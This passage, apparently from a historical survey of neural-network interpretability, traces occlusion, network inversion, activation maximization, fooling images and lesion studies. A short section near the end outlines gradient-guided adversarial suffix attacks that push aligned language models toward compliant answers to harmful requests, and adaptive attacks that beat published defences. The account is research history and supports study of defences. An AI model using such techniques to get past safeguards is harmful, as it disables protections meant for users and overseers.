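The methods in the last two rows give x₁ no importance, although it is the only input the network uses, because they measure whether the information in x₁ is available elsewhere, and x₂ also contains it. That is the right answer for a bank deciding which data to stop collecting, but it is wrong as an explanation of this particular network. The methods in the first three rows do detect that the network relies on x₁, but only by feeding it cases such as (0, 1), which never occur in the data. This network happens to give sensible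 outputs on (0, 1), but training doesn't guarantee that another network would.

### The grey square

Removing a single point from a photograph, as from a brain scan, has little effect. Zeiler and Fergus removed whole patches by sliding a grey square across the image, to test whether a classifier recognises the object or only its surroundings. They called this experiment a "sensitivity analysis", the term Moody and Utans had used for replacing an input by its mean.

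One of the resulting maps shows the probability of the correct class for each position of the square, and another shows the most probable label. For the Pomeranian, the label stays correct at most positions but changes to "tennis ball" when the square hides the dog's face. This suggests that the network had detected both objects and that the face made "Pomeranian" the more probable label.

For each photograph, they also took the feature map in the fifth layer that responded most strongly and recorded how its total activity changed as the square moved. The strongest feature and the final decision did not always depend on the same region. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture with people and a dog, the strongest feature responded to the faces, while the probability of the correct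 class depended on the dog.

Occlusion added patches, maps and measurements of hidden features to the older practice of deleting one variable at a time. Zeiler and Fergus's evidence on the original question is limited to three photographs, with no count over a larger set. Occlusion is also slower than computing a gradient, since a 20 by 20 grid of positions takes 400 forward passes and a saliency map takes one backward pass.

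A second experiment used covering to ask whether the network treats the left eye of one dog as the counterpart of the left eye of another, although nobody had taught it about eyes. Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. For image *i* they computed the change in the features of a layer,

εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ

where xᵢ holds the features for the original image and x̃ᵢ those for the covered one. They kept only the sign of each change and counted, for every pair of dogs, how often the signs differed. A low score means that covering the part has a similar effect in different dogs.

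| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5 the eyes score clearly lower than random parts, and the nose somewhat lower. In layer 7 there is practically no difference, which they suggest may be because the upper layers are distinguishing between breeds. They conclude that layer 5 establishes "some degree of correspondence". However, five dogs make only ten pairs, and there may be a simpler explanation. Features in layer 5 still correspond to particular places in the image, and the eyes of dogs facing the camera tend to be in similar places. Covering those places would change similar features even if the network did not represent eyes at all. Covering random patches at matching positions in all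 five photographs would have tested this.

### Is a grey square an absence?

The grey square is close to the substitute used in 1992. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every photograph before it entered the network. The average of over a million photographs is close to plain grey, so a grey pixel enters the network as roughly zero, its mean. Although each pixel in the square has about its average value, photographs rarely contain a flat square with four sharp edges, and a network full of edge detectors will respond to it. The probability of "pomeranian" could therefore fall because of the edges the square adds as well as the part of the image it hides.

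The experiment partly addresses this objection. The same square, with the same edges, covers every position in turn, and at most positions the label doesn't change, so the square's presence alone can't explain why the face matters and the background doesn't. The square could still disturb the network more in some places than in others, for example by breaking up an outline.

In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) filled the removed pixels with plausible values instead of grey. They cited and built on Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's 2008 method, so this was not an independent rediscovery. They removed patches of pixels instead of single features, and drew the replacement values from a distribution that depends on the surrounding pixels. The 2008 shortcut had ignored the other features of the case. A patch's score is the resulting change in log-odds,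 so the picture can show evidence for a class in one colour and evidence against it in another. The method, called prediction difference analysis, approximates for images what Suermondt's belief networks had computed exactly, an average over the missing values given all the remaining ones.

Filling the gap with plausible content recreates the case in the fourth row of the table, though. If a program replaces a dog's face with another convincing one, the classifier will still output "dog", and the face will seem unimportant. The more convincing the replacement, the lower the score a predictable part of the image can get. Zintgraf and her co-authors used a simple statistical model of small neighbourhoods, which can't generate a face, so their maps are less affected than maps made with a modern image generator would be.

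Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, allow another approach. They receive an image as a list of patches, so one can delete a patch without replacing it. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blanking out patches pushes a convolutional network towards unrelated classes such as "crossword puzzle", and that a transformer with the patches deleted is much less prone to this. Deletion removes the sharp edges, but a transformer trained on complete images has still not been trained on lists with gaps. No substitute, however natural, can make the rows of the table agree either, because whether a network uses a patch is a separate question from whether it could do without it.

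## Optimising the input: network inversion and activation maximization

Occlusion hides part of a picture and measures how the network's output changes. Researchers in both periods also worked in the other direction, choosing an output and searching for an input that would produce it. In the early period they called this network inversion.

In August 1992, Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University asked a Usenet discussion group for papers on network inversion. Linden, who worked at the German research centre GMD, replied with a short history and a list of 20 references, the earliest a 1986 paper by Ronald Williams. Linden wrote that others had arrived at the idea independently, including Risto Miikkulainen and Michael Dyer in 1988, and Linden and a colleague, J. Kindermann, at about the same time. *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (Lu, Kita and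 Nishikawa, 1999) also credits Williams with the method and Linden and Kindermann with an independent rediscovery. Researchers had reinvented inversion within three years of its first publication. Linden's list omits another case, a 1988 paper by J. P. Lewis on composing melodies, which also does not cite Williams.

### Running a network backwards

In *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, Williams points out that, given any two of a network's input, weights and output, one can solve for the third. A forward pass finds the output, training finds the weights, and backpropagation to the input layer finds the input.

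Williams used a miniature version of NETtalk, a well-known network that turned English text into speech sounds. Linden's post wrongly says that Williams used NETtalk's own data. The miniature version covered seven words: can, car, con, wan, war, was and won. It took in three letters at a time and output the sound of the middle one. To make it spell, Williams fixed the weights, specified a sound, and adjusted the letter units in about 50 small steps. The most active unit in each position then gave the letter. Williams supplied the sounds one at a time. After the two sounds that "was" shares with "won", the network gave the vowel as *o*, then changed it to *a* when the final *z* sound arrived. It settled on the right vowel in every such experiment, but with only seven possible words, this shows little more than that the procedure works.

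Linden and Kindermann developed the method for any continuous network with several layers. It goes as follows:

1. Choose a target value tₖ for each output.
2. Choose a starting input *x*.
3. Run the network forward and compute the error E = ½ Σₖ (yₖ − tₖ)².
4. Propagate the error back to the inputs, which gives ∂E/∂xᵢ with the weights fixed.
5. Replace each xᵢ by xᵢ − η · ∂E/∂xᵢ, where η is a small step size, and return to step 3 until the outputs are close enough to their targets.

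They warned that many inputs can produce the same target output and that the starting point determines which one the method finds. For example, with the network y = tanh(3x₁) + 0.5x₂, a target of 1.5 and very small steps, three starting points lead to three different inputs.

| Starting input | Input found |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.82, 1.03) |
| (2, 0) | (2.00, 1.00) |
| (−1, 0) | (0.02, 2.89) |

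All three are correct, as is every other point on the curve x₂ = 3 − 2 tanh(3x₁), so the answer depends as much on the path as on the network. When the search starts at (2, 0), the hidden unit is saturated, so x₁ has almost no gradient and almost only x₂ changes. When it starts at (0, 0), x₁ has the larger gradient at first and moves until the hidden unit begins to saturate.

Larger networks leave far more freedom in the choice of input. In *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks* (1990), Rossen computed an input directly by undoing the network one layer at a time. Rossen pointed out that any change that the first layer's weights turn into zero can be added to this input without affecting any later unit. A network with 256 pixels and 30 units in its first hidden layer has at least 226 independent directions of this sort.

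Linden doubted that a direct calculation was possible when many inputs lead to the same output. David DeMers, a researcher in San Diego, replied within a day that it was possible, because "you just have to select one". DeMers called this a regularization problem, meaning that one needs an extra preference to choose among the answers that fit. He also said that control engineers already knew the gradient method well.

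### The smallest pattern that makes a V

One such preference is for an input with as little in it as possible. Kindermann and Linden had used it by 1989 in experiments on recognising letters. While the error signal adjusted the input, they also applied "input decay", which steadily pulled the input values towards zero. Only the parts that the network needed to recognise the letter survived. They called these parts minimal microfeatures and saw them as a first step towards a network that could explain itself. A given letter had more of them when noise had been added to the training data, perhaps because a network that can't rely on any single pixel learns to use several. Linden's post also mentions experiments with handwritten digits.

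By 1995, users of the Stuttgart simulator SNNS could run a similar search by pressing a button. They clicked on the output units that should be active, and the search began from a uniform input. The manual page *Inversion Display* (Mache, 1995) describes a setting called the "second approximation", which favours inputs with either many or few active units. The manual's example shows the fewest active inputs the network needs to recognise the letter V, next to the original V.

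Mache warns that the algorithm is "very unstable" and that a slight change of settings can keep it from ever finishing. In one successful run printed in the manual, the error was 0.4997 after 50 cycles and 0.4990 after 250, then fell to zero by cycle 269. A saturated unit probably held up the search until the unit left the flat part of its activation curve.

The letter V example shows only one small set of pixels that is enough for this network to recognise a V. The search used one starting point and one preference, so another run might find a different set. A real V also contains more pixels than this minimum, so the network may use others when it classifies one.

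### Melodies and doodles

In *Creation By Refinement*, Lewis (1988) aimed to make a computer create new things, rather than to explain a network. Rules for composing music have many exceptions, so Lewis trained a network as a critic instead of writing rules. The training data were 30 five-note melodies, each with a judgement of whether it was well formed. The network had seven inputs per note, two hidden layers and one output for the judgement. Lewis then started with random input values and adjusted them by gradient descent until the output indicated a good melody.

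Like the good examples, the new melodies moved mostly by steps and by the intervals of a chord. Most of the good examples also began and ended on the same note, but the new melodies did not. Lewis thus used inversion, almost in passing, to find a preference that the network had not learned.

The paper also explains why this works for any network trained by gradient descent. An input value has the same effect as a weight on a connection from an imaginary unit whose value is always 1, so a procedure that computes derivatives for weights can also compute them for inputs.

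Lewis also foresaw the main difficulty, which is that inversion can return an illegal input. A network trained to output 1 for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), may also output 1 all along the line between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Inversion can then return (0.5, 0.5). Because the training examples don't specify the output at such points, Lewis proposed adding unwanted creations to the training set as counterexamples and retraining the network.

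Lewis (1991), in *Shape and Texture Generation by Neural Network Creation Paradigm*, put this into practice with doodles. The program repeatedly paused training, generated doodles from the partly trained network, and added them to the training set with a verdict on each. The standard was lenient, and any doodle passed if it was neither too straight nor too jumbled.

Briot's *From Artificial Neural Networks to Deep Learning for Music Generation* (2020) describes Lewis's method as a precursor of Deep Dream, a 2015 Google program that changes an image to strengthen whatever patterns a network has detected in it. Both methods use the gradient with respect to the input to change that input, though Deep Dream usually starts from a photograph instead of random values.

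### Searching for the border between classes

Other researchers used inversion to choose training data. According to Linden's post, inversion easily produces inputs very close to the border between two classes. A person can then give such an input its correct class, and training on it moves the border.

Hwang, Choi and colleagues (1990), in *Classification boundaries and gradients of trained multilayer perceptrons*, made this systematic for networks that classify inputs as 0 or 1. They inverted a partly trained network for an output of 0.5, which marks the network's current boundary between the two classes. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (1991), in *Query-based learning applied to partially trained multilayer perceptrons*, describe how they then used the gradient at each boundary point, which measures how steeply the output changes there, to generate pairs of new inputs. An "oracle", meaning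 any source of correct answers, classified these inputs, and training continued with them. The researchers applied the method to judging whether an electric power system was secure.

The method is useful when correct answers are slow to obtain. Saad, Choi and colleagues (2003), in *Query-Based Learning for Aerospace Applications*, trained a network to predict whether a pilot could safely eject from a fighter jet, given eight quantities such as altitude, speed and roll angle. A simulation program could compute the answer for any case in about four seconds, but covering the eight quantities with a reasonably fine grid would have taken some 35 years. Inversion let them concentrate the simulations on cases near the border between safe and unsafe.

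Lu and colleagues trained a network to tell which points of a plane lie inside a triangle. They started with 40 random points, inverted the network to find 14 points on or near its current border, labelled these correctly and trained it again. After four rounds, the network had 96 training points and its border matched the triangle much better than that of a network trained on 200 random points. Fourteen points outline a border well when a network has only two inputs, but they would leave most of it unexplored if there were hundreds.

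Engineers also used inversion to control machines. *Iterative inversion of neural networks and its application to adaptive control* (Hoskins, Hwang and Vagners, 1992) trained a network to predict how a system would respond to commands, then inverted the network while the system was running to find commands that would produce the desired response. The answer is not unique, but this does no harm here because any command that produces the response will do.

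*Inversion of feedforward neural networks* (Jensen, Reed and colleagues, 1999) surveys many ways of inverting a network, including evolutionary searches that find many solutions at once. Explanation remained one of the uses of inversion. *Neural network explanation using inversion* presents HYPINV, an algorithm that extracts rules from a network by inverting it.

### Activation maximization, 2009

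Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to know what the hidden units of deep networks respond to. Units above the first hidden layer have no weights on pixels that one could display as a picture, so the researchers looked for the input that would activate a chosen unit most strongly:

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the activation of the unit, ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and ρ is a fixed length. They started from random pixels, moved the image a step along the gradient of h(x) and rescaled it to the average length of the training images. They repeated these two steps until the activation stopped rising. For a unit in the first layer, the result is a scaled copy of its weights.

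They used "activation" to mean the weighted sum that enters the unit, before the S-shaped function is applied. The unit's own saturation therefore can't stop the search, although units in lower layers may still saturate.

They trained two types of network on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. In the networks trained on digits, some of the images for third-layer units looked roughly like digits. In those trained on natural images, gratings appeared in the second layer of one type of network, and corners in the second and third layers of the other. To test how much the starting point mattered, they ran the search from nine random starts for each unit. Most starts led to roughly the same image, and the activations reached were similar. This surprised them, because a third-layer unit is a complicated function of its input and could have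 had many separate peaks. They also fed each optimised image to the other units and found that most images strongly activated mainly the unit they were made for.

With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer converged on one image. Erhan and his co-authors suspected that the method had worked before only because digits and tiny patches are such simple images. They still expected convolutional networks to make good pictures possible for larger inputs.

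### A target or a maximum

Erhan and his co-authors call activation maximization "new (to the best of our knowledge)" and cite no work on network inversion. How much of it was new depends on how far its objective differs from that of network inversion.

In inversion, each step moves the input along

−∂E/∂x = Σₖ (tₖ − yₖ) · ∂yₖ/∂x

and in activation maximization along ∂h/∂x. Suppose a network has one output, which always stays below 1, and the target is 1. The factor t − y is then always positive, so both methods push the input in the same direction and only the length of the step differs. Lewis's critic had a single output. With a target of 1, refining a melody is activation maximization of that output, without the fixed length.

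When the network can reach the target, inversion and activation maximization do differ. Inversion stops as soon as the output is right, and usually a whole curve or surface of inputs gives that output. Activation maximization continues to the highest activation. In the example network, the highest activation among inputs of length √5 is at (0.71, 2.12), and a search confined to those inputs reaches it from practically any start, whereas inversion gave three different answers from three starts. Linden and Kindermann's warning is therefore compatible with the agreement among the nine starts of 2009, and part of the contrast comes from the methods' different objectives, not from the networks. A maximum need not be unique, however, as the larger patches showed.

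A target vector also fixes every output, whereas maximising one unit leaves the others unconstrained. Erhan and his co-authors therefore had to check separately whether their images activated other units.

In the early inversion papers, researchers optimised the input for output units, whose meaning they had chosen. The same mathematics works for a hidden unit, since one can treat it as the output of a smaller network, but this use turned inversion into a way of examining features that nobody had specified. The method of computing a gradient on the input and following it with the weights fixed dated from 1986. The 2009 work added the new purpose, the fixed length and the experiment with nine starting points.

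### From digits to photographs

In 2012 a group led by Quoc Le used the same objective on a very large network trained on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. One of its units responded to cats, and the image that maximised the unit's activation looked like a blurred cat's face.

Simonyan and his co-authors applied the method to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet in 2013, and credited Erhan and his co-authors with it. They maximised

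S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the score of a class such as "goose" and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large pixel values. The penalty does almost the same work as the fixed length of 2009. An image that maximises this expression also has the highest class score among all images of its own length, because the penalty is equal for all of them. It also resembles the input decay of 1989, which pulled unnecessary parts of a letter towards zero.

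Simonyan and his co-authors started the search from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result. The goose image contains several goose-like heads and necks at different angles, in unnatural colours. A score that rises with every additional goose feature, wherever it appears, would explain the repetition. Because they used only one starting image, their results don't show whether other starts would have produced different geese, a question the 2009 method had failed to settle at 20 by 20 pixels.

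In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tried to obtain more natural images by modifying the image in up to four ways after each gradient step: shrinking all pixel values slightly, blurring the image to suppress fine-grained noise, setting the faintest pixels to zero, and setting the pixels that contributed least to the unit's activation to zero. They estimated each pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by the derivative of the activation with respect to that pixel. Mozer and Smolensky had used the same first-order approximation in 1989 to estimate the effect of removing hidden units.

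The resulting images are much easier to recognise, partly because the researchers' blurring favours smooth images, whether or not the network responds more strongly to them. DeMers's 1992 remark applies here, since many images activate a unit strongly and the researcher must add a preference to select one. A recognisable image is good evidence that the unit responds to what the image shows, but weak evidence that it responds to nothing else.

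Yosinski and his co-authors also released a program that displayed these images next to a network's live response to a webcam. Like the inversion button in SNNS twenty years earlier, it let users explore a network by optimising its input without writing the code themselves.

### Images that fool networks

Without a preference for natural images, the search tends to produce inputs that no person would recognise. Lu and his co-authors demonstrated this in a 1999 experiment. They trained a network with 30 hidden units on 500 handwritten digits from US postcodes, in images of 16 by 16 pixels. The network classified about 80% of new digits correctly. They then computed 300 inversions for the outputs that belong to the digits 0 to 9. For each inversion, they minimised or maximised the sum of the pixels in a chosen area while requiring the output to match, rather than following the gradient from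 a random start. People could not recognise a digit in any of the 300 images, although the network classified every one as a digit.

They found the same with measurements of iris flowers. A small network classified 93% to 100% of the test flowers correctly, depending on the species. But it also assigned 240 inversions to *Iris setosa*, although each had at least one measurement near zero, which is impossible for a real flower. Lu and his co-authors concluded that ordinary test data can't reveal such errors, because that data comes from the same region as the training data.

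Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reached a very similar result in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). Using evolutionary search and gradient ascent, they produced images that looked like static or abstract patterns but that networks classified as digits or familiar objects, often with more than 99% confidence. A reader could have blamed the 1999 result on a poor network with few training examples, but the 2014 digit network misread fewer than 1% of test digits, so accuracy on real digits evidently does not prevent the problem. In both studies, the digit network had learned only to tell digits apart and had never seen an image of anything else, which is the gap in the training data that Lewis had described in 1988.

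Lewis's remedy had mixed results on this scale. Nguyen and his co-authors added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class, retrained the network and searched again. For digits, the search still found new fooling images after repeated rounds of retraining. For ImageNet photographs, retraining lowered the network's median confidence in the new images from 88% to 12%.

Adversarial examples start from a real image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a 2013 paper, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change *r* that would make a network assign an image *x* to a chosen wrong class:

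minimise ‖r‖, subject to the network assigning x + r to the wrong class

with all pixels kept within their normal range. Lu and his co-authors had posed practically the same problem in 1999. Their "inversion nearest the reference point" is the input closest to a given point that yields a given output, again within a permitted range. Szegedy and his co-authors solved theirs approximately, by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classification error. Linden and Kindermann had used a similar sum, and Lu and his co-authors had criticised it because the minimum is a compromise that generally misses the exact target output. The objection matters less for adversarial examples, which only have to cross the border between two classes.

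The new findings in 2013 were that the necessary change to a photograph was too small for people to see, and that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others trained separately. Lu and his co-authors had used random points as references, not real examples, so they had no occasion to notice how close a real image is to the nearest input that the network gets wrong. The early work described here also does not report that errors carry over from one network to another.

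Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then trained networks on such examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction raised the error. On handwritten digits, this adversarial training reduced a network's error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Lewis, Linden and Kindermann, and Hwang and colleagues had already generated difficult inputs and trained on them, but they needed a person or a simulation to label each new input. Invisible changes don't alter which digit an image shows, so Goodfellow and his co-authors could reuse the original label and generate new examples at every training step with little extra computation. This made the old idea practical for large networks, though only for errors on inputs very close to real data.

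### Optimised text

Researchers now optimise the inputs of language models in much the same way, mostly to test their safeguards. Text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so one can't change it by a small amount. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, from 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues use the gradient to rank possible replacements for each token in a string added to a harmful request. They try a sample of the most promising replacements, keep the one that makes the beginning of a compliant answer most likely, and repeat. As in the inversion of 1989, the output is specified and the weights are fixed. The resulting strings are often as unreadable as the postcode digits of 1999.

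Such searches are still a standard way to test defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, using gradients, other automated searches and human testers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, from the same month, addresses the question that Linden and DeMers had debated. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that different texts almost surely produce different internal states in a transformer language model, and they gave an algorithm that recovers the exact text from those states. The model's full internal state therefore identifies a single prompt, even though many prompts may lead to the same answer.

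## Looking at hidden units: weight diagrams, strongest inputs and lesions

For a unit in the first hidden layer, activation maximization only returns a scaled copy of the unit's weights. Networks in the early period rarely had more than one hidden layer, so researchers could see what a unit responded to by drawing its weights.

### Weight diagrams

Researchers usually drew a network's weights as a Hinton diagram, named after Geoffrey Hinton, who used it for the family-tree network of 1986. Each hidden unit gets a block, and each of its weights gets a square in that block, white for positive and black for negative, with a size that shows the weight's magnitude. If the squares are laid out like the inputs, the block is a picture of the pattern that the unit responds to.

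Weight diagrams also work for sounds if the inputs are frequency bands. Plaut and Hinton (1987), in *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, trained a network to distinguish noisy patterns resembling formants, the bands of strong frequencies in speech. Its hidden units became complementary filters, so one unit's weights can be fully understood only alongside those of the others. Gorman and Sejnowski (1988) interpreted the weights of networks that distinguished sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a rock. Their networks classified up to 90.4% of new echoes correctly, about as well as three trained listeners, who scored between 88% and 97% on echoes from the same collection.

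The subject soon reached hobbyists, through Touretzky and Pomerleau (1989), in *What's hidden in the hidden units?*, an article in the computer magazine *BYTE*.

### A symmetry detector, drawn and checked

In *Neural Network Visualization* (1989), Wejchert and Tesauro of IBM objected that a square's position in a Hinton diagram has little to do with the weight's position in the network. Their "bond diagram" shows each unit as a circle and each weight as a triangle pointing from one unit towards the other. The triangle's length shows the size of the weight, and its colour shows the sign.

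Wejchert and Tesauro used it on a network with six inputs and two hidden units that had learned to detect symmetrical rows, the same task as in 1986. The diagram showed a hierarchy in which the outermost pair of inputs had the largest weights and the pairs further in had smaller ones. They concluded that the network makes its main decision on the outer pair and further decisions on the others. In other runs a different pair could have the largest weights, depending on the random initial weights.

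Rumelhart and his co-authors had explained in 1986 why the sizes must differ. In their network, the two inputs of a mirror-image pair had weights of equal size and opposite sign, and the sizes for the three pairs were in the ratio 1:2:4. Suppose one hidden unit has the weights 4, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −4. A symmetrical row such as 110011 gives 4 + 2 − 2 − 4 = 0. The row 100110 gives 4 − 1 − 2 = 1, which switches the unit on. The other hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so it switches on when the first unit's sum is negative. The output is on only if both hidden units are off.

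There are only 64 possible rows, so one can check this explanation on all of them. The weighted inputs add up to zero for the eight symmetrical rows and for none of the other 56. If all the weights had the same size, they would also add up to zero for 12 asymmetrical rows, such as 100010, and the network would get those rows wrong.

Wejchert and Tesauro also animated the training. The signs of the weights settled early and their relative sizes later. In successful runs, the two hidden units ended with either opposite or matching weights. If the weights match, the thresholds must differ, so that one unit switches on just below a sum of zero and the other just above it. In failed runs, one unit had usually started with some wrong signs, which training could not correct. Wejchert and Tesauro suggested steering the units in the right direction at the start.

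Their workstation could animate only about 30 weights in real time, and they hoped to extend the method to tens of thousands. Weight diagrams were also hard to interpret. In a 1993 conference paper, *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz and Elman complained that the most notable thing about a weight diagram is often its complexity, and that networks trained on the same problem can have very different diagrams. Some researchers made the diagrams easier to read by building the network from approximately correct rules before training it. Each hidden unit then started with a known meaning, and the diagram showed how training had changed it.

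### Where a unit sends its signal

A diagram of a unit's incoming weights shows what the unit detects, but not how the network uses that information. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to work out the curvature of simple surfaces from their shading. The hidden units developed receptive fields (patterns of sensitivity across the image) that closely resembled those of neurons in the visual cortex. Neuroscientists commonly thought these neurons detected edges or bars, and nobody had associated them with shading.

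Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that one cannot deduce a neuron's function from its receptive field alone. One also needs to know its connections to later stages, which they called its projective field. The network proves that a unit that looks like an edge detector can have another function, though it doesn't prove that those neurons in the brain compute curvature.

Sanger's contribution analysis (1989) put both sides of a unit into one number. As Shultz and Elman describe it, the contribution of a hidden unit to an output is

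c = w · a · s

where *a* is the unit's activation for a given input and *w* is its weight to the output. The sign *s* is +1 if the output should be on and −1 if it should be off, so a positive contribution pushes the output towards the correct answer. The following invented figures, for an output that should be on, show why Sanger used the product.

| Hidden unit | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
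|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.02 | 10 | 0.20 |

Unit A is the most active and unit C has the largest weight, but unit B contributes most to the weighted sum at the output. Silencing a unit changes that sum by exactly w · a, ignoring the sign. Mozer and Smolensky's estimate of relevance, from the same year, has the same form but is only approximate. Sanger's figure is exact because the weighted sum, unlike the error, is linear in the activation.

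Bullinaria's mid-1990s chapter *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* shows how activations alone can mislead. The network had 300 hidden units and pronounced all 2,998 one-syllable English words in its training data correctly. When Bullinaria grouped words by the similarity of their hidden activations, "pint" landed among words like "tint", and "give" among words like "gibe", as if the network had missed these exceptions. The grouping treated all 300 units as equally important, although they affect the output by different amounts. When Bullinaria weighted the activations by the outgoing weights, the exceptions moved to the correct side of the border between pronunciations, usually close to it.

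Bullinaria then looked for a direction in the space of activations that would separate words with a long *i* from words with a short one. With 160 words the separation was perfect, but it was also perfect when Bullinaria assigned the words to two groups at random, because 300 units are enough to separate 160 points into any two groups. Finding a distinction in the hidden activations therefore does not prove that the network uses it.

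Sanger had applied contribution analysis to a small version of NETtalk. Shultz and Elman extended it to networks in which some connections skip the hidden layer, so that hidden activations don't show everything that affects the output. One of their networks had to tell which of two interlocking spirals a point belongs to. Opposite points, (x, y) and (−x, −y), always lie on different spirals, yet the main patterns of contributions treated them alike. Shultz and Elman realised that the sign *s* was partly responsible, because it reverses all the contributions for one of the spirals. They considered leaving it out, since a network has no access to the correct answer when it computes its output, but without the sign one can't see which contributions help and which do harm.

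Methods from the later period again used the product of activation and weight. In *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* (2013), Landecker, Thomure and colleagues proposed "contribution propagation" to explain single decisions of networks with several layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation, from 2015, uses the same product. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander (2026) again argues against relying on activations, because they cover only the receptive-field half of a unit's role.

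### Lesions

Psychologists removed hidden units and connections to imitate brain damage. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury, may read "river" as "ocean", an error of meaning. They also confuse words that look alike. These seem to be different faults, so it was puzzling that almost all known patients have both.

Hinton and Shallice (1991) trained a network to turn the letters of a word into features describing its meaning, and then damaged it. Guest, in a later paper on simulated damage, counts this among the earliest uses of the technique and dates the first version of the work to a 1989 technical report. Plaut and Shallice (1993) report in *Deep Dyslexia* that the damaged network made both semantic and visual errors. Hinton and Shallice found this combination after damage to almost any part of the network, so a patient who makes both kinds of error need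 not have two separate injuries.

Their explanation is that damage can change which meaning the network settles on. The network's units feed back to one another, so their activity changes for a while before it settles on the nearest meaning the network has learned. Each meaning has a surrounding region from which activity will settle on it. Damage shifts the borders between these regions, and the activity for "river" may then settle on the neighbouring meaning, "ocean". Words that look alike start from nearby points, so the same shift can also send one of them to the other's meaning.

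Bullinaria damaged the reading network in several ways, including removing random hidden units. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor gave the clearest picture. The activations of all words drifted in roughly the same direction, so the words nearest a border crossed it first. These were mostly rare words with irregular pronunciations, which the network then pronounced by the regular rule. People with surface dyslexia make the same errors. Other patients lose the ability to read invented words but can still read familiar ones. None of Bullinaria's types of damage reproduced that disorder, so the network is incomplete as a model of reading.

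The effect of a lesion also depends on the size of the network. Bullinaria divided each hidden unit's contribution by the total that reaches the output. If the ratio is greater than 1, removing that unit reverses the sign of the total and changes the answer. Every input depended on at least one such contribution in the smallest networks that could learn one task, but none did in networks with more than about 150 hidden units. Bullinaria concluded that a network needs tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units before removing a single unit stops mattering, and warned against drawing conclusions about brains from lesions in small networks.

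### Above the first layer

In Zeiler and Fergus's network, a first-layer unit has weights on a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, and one can display these weights as a small picture. A second-layer unit has weights on the outputs of 96 kinds of first-layer unit, so displaying them would give 96 small grids whose squares do not represent pixels.

Combining the weights of the two layers does not give a higher unit one fixed picture either. Multiplying the weights along each path to the pixels would do so if every unit just passed on its weighted sum. But a rectified linear unit outputs zero for some images, and the paths through it then contribute nothing, so the higher unit's picture depends on the image.

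Zeiler and Fergus therefore made a picture for one image at a time, by running the network's operations in reverse:

1. Show the network an image and record the activity in every layer.
2. Keep one activity in the layer of interest and set the rest of that layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region, so the program has recorded where that value was and now puts it back there.
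4. Set any negative values to zero.
5. Apply the layer's weights in reverse, which spreads each value over the units below that feed into it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the signal reaches the pixels.

To see the range of patterns that activated a feature map, they did this for the nine images that activated it most, and printed each projection next to the matching piece of the photograph. Second-layer units responded to corners and to edges between colours, third-layer units to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer units to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer units to whole objects, such as keyboards, in various positions. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer feature map seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

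They checked some of the projections by occlusion. When the grey square covered the part of the photograph that appeared in the projection, the feature map's activity fell sharply. This confirms that the projections show roughly the right part of the image, at least in the three photographs published, but not that every detail is correct.

Zeiler and Fergus also used their pictures to improve the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues. They found that its first layer largely missed patterns of medium fineness. They also saw artefacts in the second layer, which they blamed on the first layer moving across the image in steps of four pixels. They reduced the steps to two pixels and the patches it examined from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, and the new network classified photographs better. Wejchert and Tesauro had likewise used their diagrams to find out why training went wrong, but only for networks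 small enough to draw in full.

### How the projection differs from the gradient

Simonyan and colleagues proved that this reverse pass differs from backpropagation only at the rectified linear units, where it blocks negative signals, while backpropagation blocks signals to units that were off. In a small example that shows how much this can matter, a higher unit receives input from three lower ones and sends back a signal of 1.

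| Lower unit | State for this image | Weight to the higher unit | Signal passed on by the gradient | Signal passed on by the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | on | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
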